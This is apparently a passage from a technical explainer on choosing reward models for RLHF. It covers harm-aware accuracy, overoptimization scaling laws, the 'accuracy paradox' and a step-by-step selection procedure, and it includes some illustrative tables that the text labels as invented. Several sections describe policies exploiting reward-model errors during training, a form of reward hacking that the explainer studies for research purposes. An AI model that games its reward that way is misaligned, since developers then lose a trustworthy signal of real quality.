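Noise of this kind does lower accuracy. In the example, the second reward model would now order only 76% of pairs correctly, while the first would still be near 100%. Normalizing within each prompt therefore makes accuracy a better guide, as long as the test pairs resemble the policy's own responses.

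Without such noise, compressed scores would not show up in accuracy on either part of PPE, or in PPE's AUC, which rescales the scores for each prompt. A developer could look at the raw scores instead, preferably on the correctness part, which has 32 responses per prompt. The spread of scores may differ on responses from the developer's own policy.

### Errors that help and errors that hurt

The spacing of the scores within a prompt matters even after normalization. Rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1 rank three responses in the same order as rewards of 1, −0.9 and −1, but the first set strongly encourages the middle response and the second doesn't.

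Shang and colleagues show that the second set can be better for training even when the first is the true reward. In one of their simulations, the policy writes the best response with probability 0.05, a mediocre one with probability 0.5, and three poor ones the rest of the time. The true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1, so the average reward is 0. The gradient formula gives a push of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 toward the best response and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 toward the mediocre one. The policy moves toward the mediocre response and gets stuck there for a long time.

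Suppose the reward model also wrongly gives the mediocre response −1. The average falls to −0.90, and the pushes become 0.095 for the best response and −0.05 for the mediocre one. The policy now moves directly toward the best response. But the reward model no longer ranks the mediocre response above the three poor ones, so its accuracy on the seven pairs of unequal quality drops from 100% to 57%.

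The paper sorts errors by their effect on training:

| Error by the reward model | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A poor response scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the policy may learn to write the poor response |
| A poor but common response gets a middling score | Harmful: the policy may get stuck on it |
| A response gets a wrong score that is below the policy's average | Usually harmless: the response becomes rarer anyway |
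| A response that the policy almost never writes gets a wrong score | Harmless: it has almost no influence on the updates |
| A mediocre but common response gets a low score | Can be helpful: the policy doesn't get stuck on it |

The proofs cover a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients, but the team also observed the effect in real language models. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, one of which it already followed much more often than the other. When each instruction earned half a point, the policy could end up learning only the easier one. When it earned a point only for following both, it learned both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. Giving no credit for mediocre responses can therefore either help or hurt when the policy rarely writes a good one.

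Correctness items are good for detecting the first error in the table when the poor response is wrong, but they reveal little about mediocre responses. Human votes cover mediocre responses, but they don't show whether the winner is excellent or merely adequate, so they can't distinguish a helpful error from a harmful one.

### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues turned part of this table into a new score. Harm-aware accuracy forgives a wrong ordering if the worse response still scores below the average for the policy's own responses. For a pair, it requires

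$$r(x, y_{\text{worse}}) < \max\{\,r(x, y_{\text{better}}),\ \bar V(x)\,\},$$

where $\bar V(x)$ is the average score of ten responses that the policy wrote to the same prompt. This takes some extra sampling, but far less computation than a training run.

They compared the scores on four policies, each trained with 13 reward models. Besides correlation, they report the selection regret, which is the share of the best available gain that a developer loses by picking the top-scoring reward model:

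$$\text{regret} = 100 \times \frac{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{chosen}}}{R_{\text{best}}}.$$

The table gives each score's Spearman correlation with the true gain, then its regret, both recomputed from the published results. The first two scores use responses to the training prompts, and the third uses RewardBench 2 items.

| Policy | Ordinary accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy | Ordinary accuracy, RewardBench 2 |
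|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14, 26% | 0.29, 0% | −0.24, 28% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11, 18% | 0.39, 0% | −0.40, 24% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21, 16% | −0.19, 22% | −0.89, 25% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34, 3% | 0.34, 3% | 0.18, 6% |

Selecting by harm-aware accuracy gave the best reward model for both Llama policies. For OLMo, it gave a worse one than ordinary accuracy did, and for Qwen, the two measures ranked the reward models identically. The Qwen policy had no chat training, so its own responses probably scored so low that there were almost no errors that harm-aware accuracy would ignore.

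On RewardBench 2 items, the same reward model came out best on both scores for every policy, and it was never a good choice. ArmoRM relabeled these items and also labeled the responses to the training prompts, so a different source of labels can't explain the lower correlations. The team concludes that test prompts should resemble the training prompts, though the responses and the number of responses per item also differed.

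The same reward model can improve one policy and make another worse. InternLM2-1.8B scored barely above chance on *Personalized RewardBench* but still trained the second-best policy there. On pairs from the training prompts, it ordered 82.8% correctly, the sixth-best result of the 13 reward models. OLMo gained more from it than from any other reward model, but it made two other policies much worse. According to a GPT judge, the smaller Llama policy won only 0.9% of comparisons with the version from before training, and the Qwen policy won 19%.

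InternLM2-1.8B had the second-lowest accuracy on RewardBench 2, which was a warning sign. But the only model that scored lower, RM-Gemma-2B, produced the second-largest gain for both OLMo and the larger Llama policy. A developer who rejected the two lowest scorers would have avoided two very poor results but also missed some of the best ones.

The result also depends on the outcome measure. When the GPT judge evaluated the larger Llama policy, the reward model that was most accurate on the training prompts, Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, produced the lowest win rate (64.6%), and the least accurate, RM-Gemma-2B, produced the highest (76.9%). This may be partly because the judge favors longer responses, whereas the OffsetBias model's training data discourage favoring length.

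Shang and colleagues consider robust evaluation of reward models an unsolved problem. They suspect that rankings contain too little information about the true reward for any ranking-based score to work well, and that benchmarks often lack the relevant prompts and responses. Both objections apply equally to checkable-answer and human-preference test sets.

### Overoptimization

A test set is fixed, but the policy keeps changing. As training goes on, it writes more of whatever the reward model likes, including responses that were too rare to appear in any test set. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measures the consequences by using one "gold" reward model as the true judge and optimizing policies against other, imperfect reward models. The gold score first rises and then falls as the policy moves away from its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the curve has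 the form

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. A small change in $b$ can therefore make a large difference to how long training remains useful, as this invented example with $a = 1$ shows.

| Divergence from the starting policy | Gold score, $b$ = 0.4 | Gold score, $b$ = 0.3 |
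|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.84 | 1.19 | 1.23 |
| 20 | 1.79 | 2.46 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 3.09 |

The second row corresponds to best-of-16, where the policy's KL divergence from its starting point is at most $\ln 16 - 15/16$, or 1.84. The two reward models are nearly tied there, but much further out one policy is still improving while the other has lost more than half of its peak gain. The comparison is rough, because reinforcement learning needs more divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold score and overoptimizes more slowly.

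In the same experiments, larger policies gained less from optimization but overoptimized by about the same amount. Penalizing policies for drifting from their starting point did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence.

Overoptimization also occurs with DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same curve fits win rates for DPO and similar methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

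The amount of data used to train a reward model limits how far a policy can usefully diverge from its starting point. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds that the true gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\ln M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the divergence allowed. Ten times as much data therefore adds only a constant amount to the useful divergence. The formula fits experiments in which a 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the judge and the imperfect reward models had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters.

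Checkable-answer items can give an early warning if they include many responses per prompt, as with the falling best-of-K curves on MBPP-Plus. But best-of-32 sampling moves a policy at most 2.5 nats of KL divergence from its starting point, so a flat or rising curve doesn't show that a long training run is safe. Human-preference pairs don't produce such a curve, and they can't reveal a bias that the reward model shares with the voters.

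### Tied in best-of-N, far apart under PPO

The gap that Malik and colleagues reported between best-of-N and PPO results also appears in a smaller experiment with a single policy. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained several reward models on MultiPref, where annotators often disagree. One learned from the share of annotators who preferred each response, and another learned only from the majority's choice. A third, the Gaussian model, predicted both a score and its uncertainty. All three had the same 3-billion-parameter Llama base. The policy was a smaller Llama model, and a separate reward model, UltraRM-13b, evaluated the results on 500 prompts.

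The three reward models performed similarly in best-of-N sampling, but under PPO the majority-label and Gaussian models soon made the policy worse. The team attributes this to the policy exploiting errors in those two models.

| Reward model | RewardBench (%) | PPE, human part (%) | Under PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of annotators | 71.7 | 59.3 | Held up better |
| Majority label | 75.9 | 57.1 | Soon degraded |
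| Gaussian | 73.2 | 57.7 | Soon degraded |

The human part of PPE ranks the right model first, whereas RewardBench ranks it last. This only weakly supports using human votes, because the comparison covers just three reward models and has no scores on PPE's correctness part. The human part also misranked one of the team's new reward models, which was trained with additional labels marking responses as good, normal or bad. That model's accuracy on the human part was 58.2%, lower than the share-based model's, yet the team reports that its new models did better than all three earlier models under PPO. RewardBench ranked the new model above those three, at 80.4%.

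The result also shows a limit to the advice to seek high reward variance. Majority labels led to larger score differences than shares of annotator votes did, because a majority label counts a 60–40 split as a clear win. Larger differences speed up both training and the exploitation of the reward model's errors. Fang and colleagues did not test whether this caused the decline.

### The accuracy paradox

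Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. They used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older language model, to write long answers to factual questions, with separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. They stopped training the reward models at different points to get accuracies from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. In all three tasks, the best policy came from a moderately accurate reward model.

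Moderate accuracy may not itself be an advantage. The final judges were also reward models, with accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, hardly better than the best reward models being tested. Their errors could easily change which policy came first. Chen and colleagues also looked for the best result among many combinations of reward model and training length. If 20 reward models were equally good, the most accurate one would come first by chance only one time in 20. They acknowledge that they used one dataset, one family of policies and one reward-model architecture.

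The paper's explanation is that the reward models that trained the best policies suited the task better and made training more stable. For relevance and completeness, these models gave more variable rewards than the most accurate ones, which would fit the theory of reward variance, but for factuality they gave less variable rewards. However, the paper measures variation over training, while the theory concerns variation across responses to the same prompt.

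Razin and colleagues cite the paradox as evidence that accuracy alone is not enough to judge a reward model, but they reject the idea that highly accurate reward models are inherently worse for training. According to their theory, at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train policies well and others train them badly. They also found that policies trained with accurate reward models typically reach the same true gain with less drift from the starting policy, and that policies trained with inaccurate ones stop improving sooner. Therefore, if two reward models separate the policy's responses equally well, a developer has no reason to prefer the less accurate one.

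## How can a team find out which test set to trust for its own training run?

A team can rarely prove which test set predicts better for its own training run. If the two predict almost equally well, telling them apart can take 60 or more reward models, each with its own training run. The team can still choose well among a few candidate reward models by using both test sets to discard the bad ones, testing the rest on its own policy's responses, and making short training runs with the two or three that remain. The table lists these steps in order, with costs for models of about 8 billion parameters.

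| Step | Cost | Can rule out | Can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the outcome | A decision | Changing the goal after seeing the results | A badly chosen goal |
| 2. Score on both kinds of test set | About 8 minutes per reward model | Reward models near chance | High scorers that train badly |
| 3. Sample from the policy | 16,000 responses to 500 prompts | Nothing alone, but later steps need the samples | |
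| 4. Label the samples | A checker's running time, or about 125 votes per comparison | Reward models that misjudge this policy's responses | Biases shared with the voters |
| 5. Run best-of-N | Scoring the same samples, plus about 400 votes per reward model for open-ended prompts | Reward models whose choices get worse as N grows | Failures that appear only in training |
| 6. Make short training runs | Up to 768 GPU-hours per run, plus about 780 votes | Early collapse, damage to other skills | Late decline |

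In Malik and colleagues' experiments, each PPO run took two days on 16 GPUs, while scoring a 70-billion-parameter reward model on their benchmark took about 30 minutes.

### Name the outcome before looking at scores

The team should write down one outcome that will decide which test set to trust and a few other results that must not get worse. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, RLHF raised an 8-billion-parameter model's ArenaHard score from 71.7 to 89.9 but lowered its score on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, from 66.3 to 45.5. *Nemotron-Cascade* attributes the drop partly to the reward model, which encouraged qualities that people like but that can conflict with strict instructions.

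If a program can check the outcome, the program can also supply part of the reward. In a later training stage, the same team gave each response $y$ the reward

$$\text{reward}(y) = \begin{cases} 1 + \sigma\big(\hat r(y)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ follows the instructions,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score after normalization within the prompt. A response that breaks an instruction earns nothing, however high its score. The reward model then only has to rank responses that already pass, so its accuracy on pairs of correct and incorrect responses matters less.

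### Discard low scorers on either test set

A low score is more informative than the difference between two high ones. A reward model that orders responses almost at random usually gives the policy little useful direction, whatever its other qualities. Among accurate reward models, the result depends on other things, such as the spread of their scores, their lineage and chance differences between runs. In the PPO runs by Malik and colleagues, the lowest-scoring reward models produced poor policies, and scores above a modest level brought no further gain.

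*Nemotron-Cascade* reports the same result from using RewardBench to choose a reward model. Low-scoring models typically led to poor policies, but the top scorer did not necessarily lead to the best policy. The paper also notes that RLHF itself introduces variance and that there is no consensus on a better benchmark.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found a similar pattern in creative writing. Its reward models were language models that compared two stories. The policy was trained with online DPO, which repeatedly collects judgments on the policy's newest stories. A larger judge, trained on Reddit votes, supplied the reference labels and rated the policies. One 4-billion-parameter reward model agreed with 60.0% of the reference labels before training and 83.2% after. As this large gap predicted, the trained version produced the policy with the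 higher peak rating.

Smaller differences in accuracy did not predict which judge would produce the higher peak. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate at every size than judges that answered directly, but the direct judges produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. The larger judge also answered directly, which may have favored the direct judges. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

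The cutoff should be low, perhaps 55% on each part of PPE. Sampling error is about 0.4 points on the human part and at most about one point on the correctness part, so a reward model at 55% is reliably better than chance. A reward model's lowest category score predicted human votes slightly better than its average did, so a team should look more closely at a model with a weak category but not reject it automatically. InternLM2-7B-Reward scored 44% on PPE's programming problems, yet the policy trained with it ranked third of nine in human votes.

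### Test the rest on the policy's own responses

The samples should come from the version of the policy that the reward model will train. *Nemotron-Cascade* puts RLHF before its math and code stages because RLHF makes responses shorter and less repetitive. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, puts RLHF last to give the policy less time to exploit the reward model. The same starting model would therefore write quite different responses at the RLHF stage of each recipe.

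For checkable prompts, the team can repeat the method that Frick and colleagues used for PPE and recommend for any benchmark with a checker. The method drops prompts that the policy almost always answers correctly, so a strong policy will leave few usable prompts and the team will need harder ones.

Open-ended prompts need new votes, mostly on pairs that the candidate reward models order differently. Suppose two reward models agree on 80% of pairs and one is five points more accurate. On 12.5% of all pairs, only the more accurate model is right, and on 7.5%, only the other is. Votes on the remaining 80% change both accuracies equally, so they don't help show which model is better. On the disputed pairs, the more accurate model agrees with 62.5% of the votes, and about 125 votes give an 80% chance of detecting that it is better. Random pairs would require about 620 votes for the same chance.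 The team should still collect some votes on random pairs, because two reward models can agree and both be wrong.

The team can reuse all these samples to test best-of-N. On checkable prompts, it plots how often the reward model's choice is correct as N grows, and rejects any reward model whose curve clearly falls. On open-ended prompts, voters compare the reward model's choice with a random response from the same policy. With 400 votes, the margin of error is about five percentage points. A good result is enough to justify using the reward model for best-of-N, but not for training, because best-of-16 results did not predict PPO gains in the experiment by Malik and colleagues.

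### Make a few short training runs

Newer recipes often use generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before they score. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) used two public benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, and an internal validation set to track one during its training. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) adopted the same approach, whereas the first *Nemotron-Cascade* used a reward model that returns only a score. Teams also need training runs to judge generative reward models, because the two in *R-Align* that scored nearly the same on three benchmarks produced very different policies.

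Training runs can also expose prompts that a reward model can't score reliably. *Rufus-Air* used Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B because it was open and made the recipe reproducible. It tested the model on three sources of prompts. The average score gap between chosen and rejected responses was widest on HelpSteer3 (6.7 points) and narrowest on HH-RLHF (4.2). Yet in the trial run with HelpSteer3 prompts, the reward rose slowly while science reasoning and instruction following got worse.

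The team settled on HH-RLHF prompts after removing examples with empty or otherwise defective responses. The final run raised the win rate on Arena-Hard's hard prompts from 83.1% to 89.1%, and scores on the instruction-following and math tests the team monitored changed by at most 1.3 points.

*Nemotron-Cascade* reports that RLHF became unstable and even collapsed when its prompts were unlike the reward model's training data. The team also left math and competitive programming prompts out of RLHF and trained those skills with checkers in later stages. In an early experiment, including math prompts in RLHF lowered the AIME25 score by 2%.

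Short runs can miss later changes in the ranking of the candidates. In the experiment by Raychev and colleagues, the policy trained with the improved 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460, below the 542 of the policy trained with the original version of that judge. A team should therefore save intermediate versions of the policy and run at least the winning candidate to its full planned length.

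Each candidate needs at least two runs with different random seeds. Three candidates with two runs each would take about 4,600 GPU-hours at the run length Malik and colleagues used. If voters prefer a new policy to the starting one 55% of the time, a direct comparison needs about 780 votes for an 80% chance of detecting that preference.

### Choosing for a math tutor and a chat assistant

Suppose a company has four candidate reward models and wants to train a math tutor and a general chat assistant from the same policy, which solves half of the math problems it is given. The figures are invented. The math columns show how often the reward model's choice is correct, and the chat column shows how often voters prefer its choice to a random response.

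| Reward model | Correctness part (%) | Human part (%) | Math, best of 4 (%) | Math, best of 32 (%) | Chat, best of 16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 74 | 60 | 62 | 68 | 52 |
| X | 69 | 65 | 61 | 66 | 58 |
| Y | 62 | 69 | 57 | 51 | 60 |
| Z | 51 | 67 | – | – | – |

From best to worst, the reward models rank W, X, Y, Z on the correctness part and Y, Z, X, W on the human part. Z is close to chance on correctness, so the company drops it for both products. It does so even for the chat assistant because the assistant also answers factual questions, and a policy could learn to please voters with wrong answers.

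Y is unsuitable for the tutor because the solutions it picks get worse as it has more to choose from. W is a weak candidate for chat, since 52% is within the margin of error of 50%. The company does two short training runs with each remaining candidate.

| Product | Reward model | Main outcome, two runs | Result that must not get worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math tutor | W | Solves 58% and 57% of problems | Teachers prefer its explanations to the starting policy's 49% of the time |
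| Math tutor | X | Solves 55% and 54% | Teachers prefer its explanations 56% of the time |
| Chat assistant | X | Users prefer it to the starting policy 55% and 54% of the time | Math score falls by 0.5 points |
| Chat assistant | Y | Users prefer it 57% and 50% of the time | Math score falls by 4 points |

The company picks W for the tutor because the tutor trained with it solves more problems and gives explanations about as good as before. For the chat assistant it picks X, since Y gives no higher average win rate and makes the policy worse at math. The company therefore picks the top scorer on the correctness part for the tutor, but does not pick the top scorer on the human part for chat.

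The choice for the tutor would change if all its exercises had answer keys. A program could then reward correct answers during training, as in *Nemotron-Cascade*'s combined reward, and the reward model would mainly have to judge explanations, which X looks better at. X would also be a reasonable choice for both products if the company couldn't afford training runs. It has no weak result, so the selection regret would probably be small.

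### How many reward models a fair comparison needs

This procedure picks a reward model, but it doesn't show which kind of test set better predicts policy gains. To find that out, a team would have to compare $r_c$, the correlation between correctness scores and policy gains across many reward models, with $r_h$, the correlation between human-preference scores and the same gains. Because both correlations use the same policy gains, the comparison needs a test that accounts for that overlap. The online calculator *Calculation for the Test of the Difference* uses one that Steiger published in 1980.

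The test first converts each correlation to a $z$-value with Fisher's transformation. With $n$ reward models, the difference between the two $z$-values has a variance of about $(2-2s)/(n-3)$, where $s$ measures how far they rise and fall together:

$$s = \frac{r_{ch}(1-2\bar r^2) - \tfrac12 \bar r^2\,(1-2\bar r^2-r_{ch}^2)}{(1-\bar r^2)^2}.$$

Here $r_{ch}$ is the correlation between the two sets of scores and $\bar r$ is the average of $r_c$ and $r_h$. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level, the team needs

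$$n = 3 + \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(2-2s)}{(z_c-z_h)^2}.$$

Suppose the true correlations are 0.7 and 0.6. Their $z$-values are 0.867 and 0.693, which differ by 0.174, and $\bar r$ is 0.65. If the two sets of scores correlate at 0.93, then $s$ is 0.882 and $n$ is 64.1, which rounds up to 65 reward models.

Two further calculations check this result. One puts 0.7 and 0.6 into the formula for $s$ separately instead of averaging them. The other uses a similar test by Meng, Rosenthal and Rubin (1992).

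| Correlation between the two sets of scores | Steiger, averaged | Steiger, separate | Meng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 65 | 62 | 65 |
| 0.73 | 222 | 220 | 222 |
| 0.63 | 290 | 289 | 291 |

The R function *Power Analysis for Dependent Correlations (Steiger's Z-Test)* calculates sample sizes for other values. If the two sets of scores correlate more strongly with each other, a smaller sample is enough, because chance then moves both correlations in the same direction and their difference varies less.

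All three values in the first column come from experiments with PPE. Its two parts correlated at 0.93 across the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, and at 0.63 without the three deliberately bad ones. Across the nine reward models of Frick and colleagues, the recomputed correlation is about 0.73. No team would consider using a deliberately bad reward model, so a team should expect to need well over 200.

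With nine reward models and a correlation of 0.73, the chance of detecting the difference is only about 8%. About 25 reward models would be enough to detect a larger difference, such as true correlations of 0.8 and 0.5.

At 768 GPU-hours per run, testing 65 reward models would take about 50,000 GPU-hours, nearly as much as the whole RewardBench 2 project (55,000). Testing 222 would take about 170,000. The result would apply only to the policy, training method and outcome that the team tested.
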